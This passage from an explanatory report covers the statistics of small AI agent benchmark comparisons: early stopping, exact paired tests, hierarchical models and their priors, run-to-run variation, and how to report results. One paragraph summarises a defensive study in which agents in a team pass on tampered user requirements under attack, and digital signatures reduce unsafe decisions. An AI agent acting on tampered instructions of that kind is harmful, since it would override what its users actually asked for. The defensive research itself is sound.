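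Huang's percentages measure how well part of a benchmark predicts the result of the whole, not how many tasks are needed to show that an agent would win on new tasks. Even 15% of AppWorld is 88 tasks, far more than the four to seven in the invented benchmarks.

### Stopping early

Sequential designs let researchers check their results during a study and stop once the answer is clear. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, they have to use a stricter threshold at each check. Pocock's method uses the same threshold every time. The p-value has to be below 0.029 with two equally spaced checks and below 0.016 with five.

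If the invented authors had planned a check after each of their six benchmarks, the significance threshold would have been about 0.014, so their final p-value of 0.035 would not have been significant.

Allowing a study to stop early increases the maximum number of tasks it may need. The fixed design needs 79 tasks to detect a 20-point gain in the invented data. A design with two checks needs up to 88, with the first check after 44. If the true gain is 20 points, the two-check study stops at the first check 46% of the time and uses 67 tasks on average. If the methods are equally good, it nearly always runs all 88. These figures use the normal approximation, so an exact test would need somewhat more tasks.

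Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, tried Pocock's method on 1,000 pairs of models that answer questions about images. They started each comparison with 600 examples and added 100 at a time, up to about 14,400. Stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the examples when the models were more than 2 points apart, but models less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them.

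Their sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. The comparison favors the sequential method because it could use up to 12 times as much data on difficult pairs. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also notes that the savings depend on how close the models are.

Researchers can also stop testing for reasons other than a significant difference. Arviv and colleagues describe rules for stopping when the confidence interval is narrow enough, when a useful gain has become unlikely, or when the difference is clearly too small to matter. In one test, they stopped once an improvement of at least 2 points was either established or unlikely, which took 63% of the examples on average.

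Some methods let researchers check the results after every task, with no planned end. Kotawala found that such a test multiplied the number of questions required on MMLU-Pro by about 2.15, and it could no longer resolve one pair with an ordinary p-value of 0.00006. This is a serious drawback for a study with a fixed set of tasks, but the method may be worth using on a leaderboard that keeps growing.

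*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that ends the evaluation once the estimate is precise enough. A Bayesian interval depends only on the prior and the data, so its interpretation does not depend on the stopping rule. But the method does not keep the false-positive rate at 5% if researchers keep checking until the interval excludes zero. It can also fail if the model changes during the evaluation or earlier results influence the choice of later tasks.

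Stopping a study once the result is significant tends to exaggerate the gain, because the result is more likely to be significant when chance has pushed the estimate up. Early stopping also helps little on a benchmark of seven tasks. After four tasks the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, so a check at that point cannot find a significant result.

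## Analysing and reporting a comparison that stays small

Some comparisons cannot reach the sample size that a power calculation requires. RE-Bench has only seven tasks, and Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES* that a single task on some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. Researchers can still choose an analysis that suits the data and limit their claims to what the data support.

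### Four ways to present the result

An exact paired test keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% however few tasks there are. It suits a study with one main claim and a realistic chance of at least six discordant pairs. Researchers should name the test before the runs, because different aggregate tests give p-values from 0.0075 to 0.86 on the invented data. They should also check that both methods face the same tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned comparison in which the pairing was invalid even though the task names matched, because one method would have received a modified copy of each software repository and the other the original.

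Researchers can also report intervals without a verdict on significance. Arawjo's software lets users switch off p-values and see only estimates with their uncertainty. For the invented data, readers can see from "a gain of 26 points, 95% interval 4 to 46" that both a trivial gain and a huge one fit the results, which they can't see from "p = 0.035". The drawback is that many readers will just check whether the interval includes zero, which is again a significance test.

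Researchers can also limit the claim to the tasks they ran. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) gives this option a formal basis. *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

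When a claim covers only a fixed set of tasks, the only uncertainty comes from random variation between runs, so the budget is best spent on repeating runs. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks and found a lead of 0.054, mostly because of a 0.300 advantage on one task. After three runs of each configuration, the lead was 0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and the advantage on that one task had disappeared. Jarmak limits the conclusion to those five tasks.

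Finally, the study can serve as a pilot, to look for faults in the set-up and measure how much results vary. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran four inexpensive models ten times on each of ten behavioural experiments, and a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only once on each. The stronger model reproduced typical human behaviour more often, scoring 0.656 against 0.490. Fernandez and colleagues treat this as a sign that a stronger model can do better, but decline to estimate by how much. Calling a study a pilot is less convincing if researchers do so only after seeing a disappointing p-value.

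A planned exact test, an interval and a claim limited to the 34 tasks would work well together for the invented study.

### A hierarchical model of the benchmarks

Analysing each benchmark alone wastes information, and pooling all the tasks ignores differences between benchmarks. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that each benchmark has its own true gain and that these true gains come from a common distribution:

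observed gainᵢ ~ Normal( true gainᵢ, sᵢ² )

true gainᵢ ~ Normal( μ, τ² )

Here sᵢ is the standard error on benchmark i, μ is the average true gain, and τ is the spread (standard deviation) of the true gains between benchmarks. If τ and μ are known, the best estimate for a benchmark is a weighted average of its own result and μ:

estimateᵢ = wᵢ × observed gainᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) × μ, where wᵢ = τ² / (τ² + sᵢ²)

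A small benchmark has a large standard error, so wᵢ is low and the model pulls the benchmark's estimate strongly towards the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Every benchmark gets the same estimate if τ is zero, while the estimate for each benchmark is its own result if τ is very large.

The next table applies the formula to the invented data with τ set to 25 points. A standard error from only four tasks is unreliable, so the example uses the variation over all 34 tasks, which gives a standard error of 62/√n points for a benchmark with n tasks. The estimated average is then 26 points.

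| Benchmark (invented) | Tasks | Observed gain | Weight on own result | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +25 | 40% | +26 |
| B | 5 | +20 | 45% | +23 |
| C | 5 | +40 | 45% | +32 |
| D | 6 | −17 | 50% | +5 |
| E | 7 | +71 | 53% | +50 |
| F | 7 | +14 | 53% | +20 |

The model reduces the gain on E from 71 points to 50, which counteracts the exaggeration from highlighting the best result. It also turns the loss on D into a small gain, because a deficit of one task is weak evidence against the pattern on the other benchmarks. Luettgau and colleagues add that the model estimates all effects together, so analysts need no separate correction for multiple comparisons. The model can also predict the gain on a seventh benchmark, if that benchmark resembles the first six.

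*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people who had help from an LLM with people who had only the internet, on just five tasks. The analysts fitted models with a separate effect for each task and models with partial pooling, then chose a partially pooled model because it predicted held-out results better.

### Why the prior matters with six benchmarks

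In practice nobody knows τ, so the analyst has to choose a prior for it. Data from dozens of benchmarks would outweigh this choice, but six small ones provide little information about τ. In the invented data, the best-fitting τ is about 19 points, but a τ of zero fits the six gains about three-quarters as well, and a τ of 40 points about half as well.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they combine a few clinical trials. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) uses half-normal priors, which make small spreads most plausible and larger ones steadily less so. For log-odds ratios, it describes a scale of 0.5 as sensible in many applications and suggests 1.0 if very large differences between trials are possible. When methods solve about half of their tasks, these scales correspond to about 12.5 and 25 percentage points.

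The table below also includes a prior twice as wide and one that makes every spread from 0 to 100 points equally plausible. *Generalized fiducial inference for normal linear mixed models* (2012) reports that the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested a uniform prior of this kind for five or more groups. All four analyses use a flat prior for the average gain.

| Prior for the spread (invented data) | Average gain, 95% interval | Chance that the average gain is below zero | Estimated gain on D | Estimated gain on E | Chance of a true loss on a seventh benchmark |
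|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 12.5 points | +26 (+3 to +50) | 1% | +19 | +35 | 6% |
| Half-normal, scale 25 points | +26 (−1 to +53) | 3% | +13 | +41 | 11% |
| Half-normal, scale 50 points | +26 (−5 to +57) | 4% | +9 | +45 | 15% |
| Uniform, 0 to 100 points | +26 (−9 to +61) | 6% | +7 | +48 | 17% |

The average gain is the same in every row, but the interval excludes zero only with the narrowest prior. That prior assumes an average spread of 10 points, and fitting the model to the data raises the average only to 11, so the data provide little test of the assumption. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) warns that the exact form of the prior may be crucial when there are few studies.

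Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. The partial pooling in these models helps when each benchmark has few tasks, but it can't make up for having few benchmarks, because the spread across benchmarks can be estimated only from the differences between them.

*Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) advises researchers to state their hierarchical model and its priors, and in most cases to justify them. Researchers with six benchmarks should also report the result under at least two priors. Data from earlier comparisons of similar agents would be a better basis for the prior than experience with clinical trials. The normal distributions in this example are rough approximations for benchmarks of four to seven tasks. A model of the individual successes and failures would be more accurate, but it would be limited by the same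 shortage of benchmarks.

### Extra variation between repeated runs

Researchers who add repeated runs need a model of how those runs vary, usually the binomial distribution. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the number of successes in K independent runs has variance K × p × (1 − p).

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether this is enough. They started from a Rasch model, which explains each success rate by the agent's ability and the task's difficulty:

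log( p / (1 − p) ) = ability − difficulty

They then replaced the binomial distribution with a Beta-Binomial one. This lets the success rate itself vary around p, and a single concentration parameter κ controls how much. In the usual notation, the variance becomes

K × p × (1 − p) × ( 1 + (K − 1)/(κ + 1) )

A low κ means much more variation than a binomial model predicts. With five runs and a κ of 4, the variance is 1.8 times the binomial value. A within-task correlation of 1/(κ + 1), here 0.2, inflates the variance by the same amount.

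The Beta-Binomial model fitted much better on both AIME 2025 (competition mathematics problems) and Toolathlon (a benchmark for agents that use software tools). The ranking of the agents hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. A leaderboard can therefore rank agents correctly even though its intervals are too narrow for comparing two neighbouring agents.

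*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, found the same pattern. Its Beta-Binomial model scored 155 points higher than the binomial version on a measure of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 21.

The extra variation can arise even if no run influences the next. An agent may be better at a particular task than its overall ability would suggest, and all its runs on that task will differ from the model's prediction in the same direction. With one run per task the two distributions are identical, so the invented data cannot show whether there is any extra variation.

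### Uncertainty in an average over benchmarks

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compare ways to put an interval around a model's average score over several test sets. Their bootstrap resamples the questions within each test set. Their hierarchical model treats the number of correct answers Yⱼ out of Nⱼ on test set j as

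Yⱼ ~ Binomial( Nⱼ, θⱼ ), with θⱼ ~ Beta( α, β )

where α and β have priors of their own. Each model gets its own α and β, so its results on large test sets help to steady its estimates on small ones.

A bootstrap and a hierarchical model were each used to compare 16 image models on VTAB, a collection of 19 test sets, with data simulated to match the published scores. The top two models scored 68.0% and 67.6% on average. The interval for the difference was −0.1 to 0.8 points with the bootstrap and −0.3 to 0.9 with the hierarchical model, so neither method separated them. After the scores were rescaled to give each test set a similar range, the second model came out ahead.

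The bootstrap works less well on a handful of tasks than on VTAB's test sets, which have between 711 and 73,728 images. On the invented data it would give an interval of roughly +7 to +45 points for the average gain. This is too narrow, partly because A, C, E and F have no losses to resample. The bootstrap also treats the six benchmarks as fixed, so its interval does not apply to a seventh benchmark.

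Longjohn and colleagues illustrate the advantage of the hierarchical model with a simulated comparison on three test sets. Model B is truly better than model A on the smallest set and equal on the other two. The bootstrap interval for A's average minus B's runs from −5.9 to +1.0 points, which includes zero. The hierarchical interval runs from −2.1 to −0.3, entirely below zero, and so correctly favours B.

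But the priors in this example already favour B. They are equivalent to about 4,000 imaginary questions per test set, on which A scores 50% and B scores 52.5%. With no data, these priors would give an interval of about −3.8 to −1.2 points. With the data and the same prior for both models, centred on 50%, the interval would run from about −1.0 to +0.7, which includes zero. The simulation therefore shows how strongly a prior can affect the result, not that the hierarchical model is more accurate.

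Their third method shows how the winner depends on the weight given to each kind of test. One VTAB model ranked sixth overall but came first when tests with structured images counted heavily. In the invented study, if the other five benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, the baseline leads only when D has more than about two-thirds of the total weight. The direction of the average gain is therefore not sensitive to the weights, although its size is.

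### What to report

The following items cost almost nothing to report, and readers cannot reconstruct most of them from a p-value.

| Item | Why readers need it | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of benchmarks, tasks and runs | A single "n" can hide which of the three is small | 6 benchmarks, 34 tasks, 1 run per method per task |
| Results on each benchmark | The average may depend on one benchmark or hide a loss | Wins–losses of 1–0, 2–1, 2–0, 1–2, 5–0 and 1–0 |
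| Unit of analysis | It determines whether the result applies to these tasks or to other benchmarks | Task |
| The test, and when the authors chose it | A test chosen after the results can make chance look significant | Exact McNemar test on pooled tasks; date of choice missing |
| All runs made | Readers cannot otherwise detect dropped benchmarks, repeated attempts or early stopping | 68 runs, if there were no others |
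| Minimum detectable effect | It shows which real gains the study would probably have missed | About 32 points |
| Task-level data | Others can repeat the analysis, try another test or combine studies | One row for each of the 68 runs |

The 32 points in the table are the gain the exact test would detect with 80% power if the methods disagreed on 44% of tasks, as they did in the invented data. As Jarmak points out, power calculated from the observed gain largely restates the p-value.

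Task-level data can reveal instability that is not visible in the overall score. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), which tests agents that use a scientific simulator, found that results on 59% of the questions can change between runs when the overall score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 5.5 points. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) is a good example of what to publish, since its public repository contains every scored row, the frozen plans and the analysis code. Jarmak also recommends recording the versions of the model, prompts, tools and scoring program, because without them nobody can repeat the runs under the same conditions.

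### Stating the limits of a study

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, stated before their main experiment which differences it could detect. They tested whether a digital signature protects a user's requirements from tampering when agents in a team pass them to one another. One comparison had 144 pairs of results and 80% power to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points. Another had 48 pairs and could detect only differences of at least 30 points. They planned to use exact McNemar tests with a Holm correction, and wrote in the plan, "We will not add samples after seeing results."

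The figure of 12 points is somewhat optimistic, because the 144 pairs came from 48 tasks under three kinds of attack and were not fully independent. This mattered little because signed requirements reduced unsafe decisions from 69.4% to 9.0%, a drop of 60 points.

Chen and colleagues also decided in advance to test one secondary comparison formally only if it had at least 60 usable pairs. It had 61 with the main model, so they tested it. It had only four with a second model, so they described the result without testing it. They added the second model and a third after seeing the main results, but they set each new plan before starting the runs it covered, listed the changes and kept the original analysis primary. This is compatible with their promise because the new runs could not change the main p-values.

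In *CogArena*, Fernandez and colleagues report in an appendix that their shortest tests are too short to reliably detect the effects they target. One test presents dilemmas in which a car must hit somebody, and checks whether an agent shares the human preference for sparing pedestrians who obey the law. People spared them 68% of the time in the original data. Detecting a preference of that size with 80% power takes about 50 trials, but the benchmark provides six. The result is significant only if all six choices go the same way, which would happen about 10% of the time for an agent with the human preference. Fernandez and colleagues therefore call a null result on such a test weak evidence that the agent lacks the preference.

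They removed another test because, with only four trials, it could never have reached significance. For simple proportions, their software now calculates the smallest possible p-value and marks a test "untestable" if that value is not below 0.05. This prevents a lack of data from counting as a failure by the agent. Small agent comparisons could easily include the same check.

### Rewriting the invented headline

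The headline "significant overall, p = 0.035" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs. If the invented authors had planned the pooled test in advance and made no other runs, they could defend this paragraph instead:

> The new method solved 22 of 34 tasks and the baseline solved 13, with one run per method per task. The tasks came from six benchmarks, four to seven from each. The gain was 26 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 46). The new method alone solved 12 tasks and the baseline alone solved three (exact McNemar test on the pooled tasks, our only planned test, p = 0.035). This is evidence of a gain on these tasks, but it does not establish a gain on other benchmarks. An analysis that treats each benchmark as one observation gives an interval from −5 to +56 points. The gain falls to 15 points (−9 to +37) without benchmark E, and the baseline solved one more task than the new method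 on benchmark D. The study had 80% power only for gains of about 32 points, so 26 points may be an overestimate. We did not measure how much the results vary between identical runs. All 68 results are public.

An abstract can use a shorter version, such as "The new method solved 22 of 34 tasks from six benchmarks and the baseline solved 13 (exact p = 0.035); it is uncertain whether the gain extends to other benchmarks." If the authors chose the test after seeing the results, they should say so in both versions.

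### Whether strict standards shut out small groups

If reviewers required 80% power to detect a 10-point gain, many academic groups could not publish comparisons of expensive agents. Large companies would then decide which methods get tested. Some useful ideas would also be lost, since a small study may be the only way to find out whether a larger one is worthwhile.

If a paper reports a false gain, a company may switch to a more expensive agent that is no better, and other researchers may spend months building on a component that does not help.

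A hypothetical calculation suggests that small samples are not the main source of false gains. Suppose 100 groups each run a study like the invented one, with 34 tasks and the same share of discordant pairs. In 20 of the studies, the new method is truly better by 20 points, and in the other 80 there is no difference. A planned exact test would detect about seven of the real gains and report about one false gain. The main loss would be the 13 or so real gains it missed, and the significant gains would be overstated by nearly 60% on average.

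If the groups treat repeated runs as independent, which raised the false-positive rate to 29% in an earlier example, about 12 of the 80 useless methods would appear significantly better. Even if all 20 real gains also reached significance, more than a third of the reported gains would be false. Accounting for the dependence between runs would prevent most of these false gains without requiring extra runs.

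It therefore makes sense to be strict about disclosure and the wording of claims, and lenient about sample size. This helps small groups only if reviewers accept papers with modest conclusions. A reviewer who rejects "a gain on these 34 tasks" but accepts "significant overall" rewards authors for overstating the same data.

The amount of evidence needed should also depend on the decision. A prompt change that is free and easy to undo may be worth adopting after a small study. Replacing a company's agent with one that costs five times as much requires a larger test, which the company that would benefit can often afford more easily than the researchers who proposed the method.

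Public task-level data would help small groups most. If a baseline's developers publish its result on every task, another group can run only its own method under the same conditions and still make a paired comparison, at about half the cost. Later researchers could also combine several small studies, and use the gains on many benchmarks to choose a realistic prior for how much gains vary between benchmarks.
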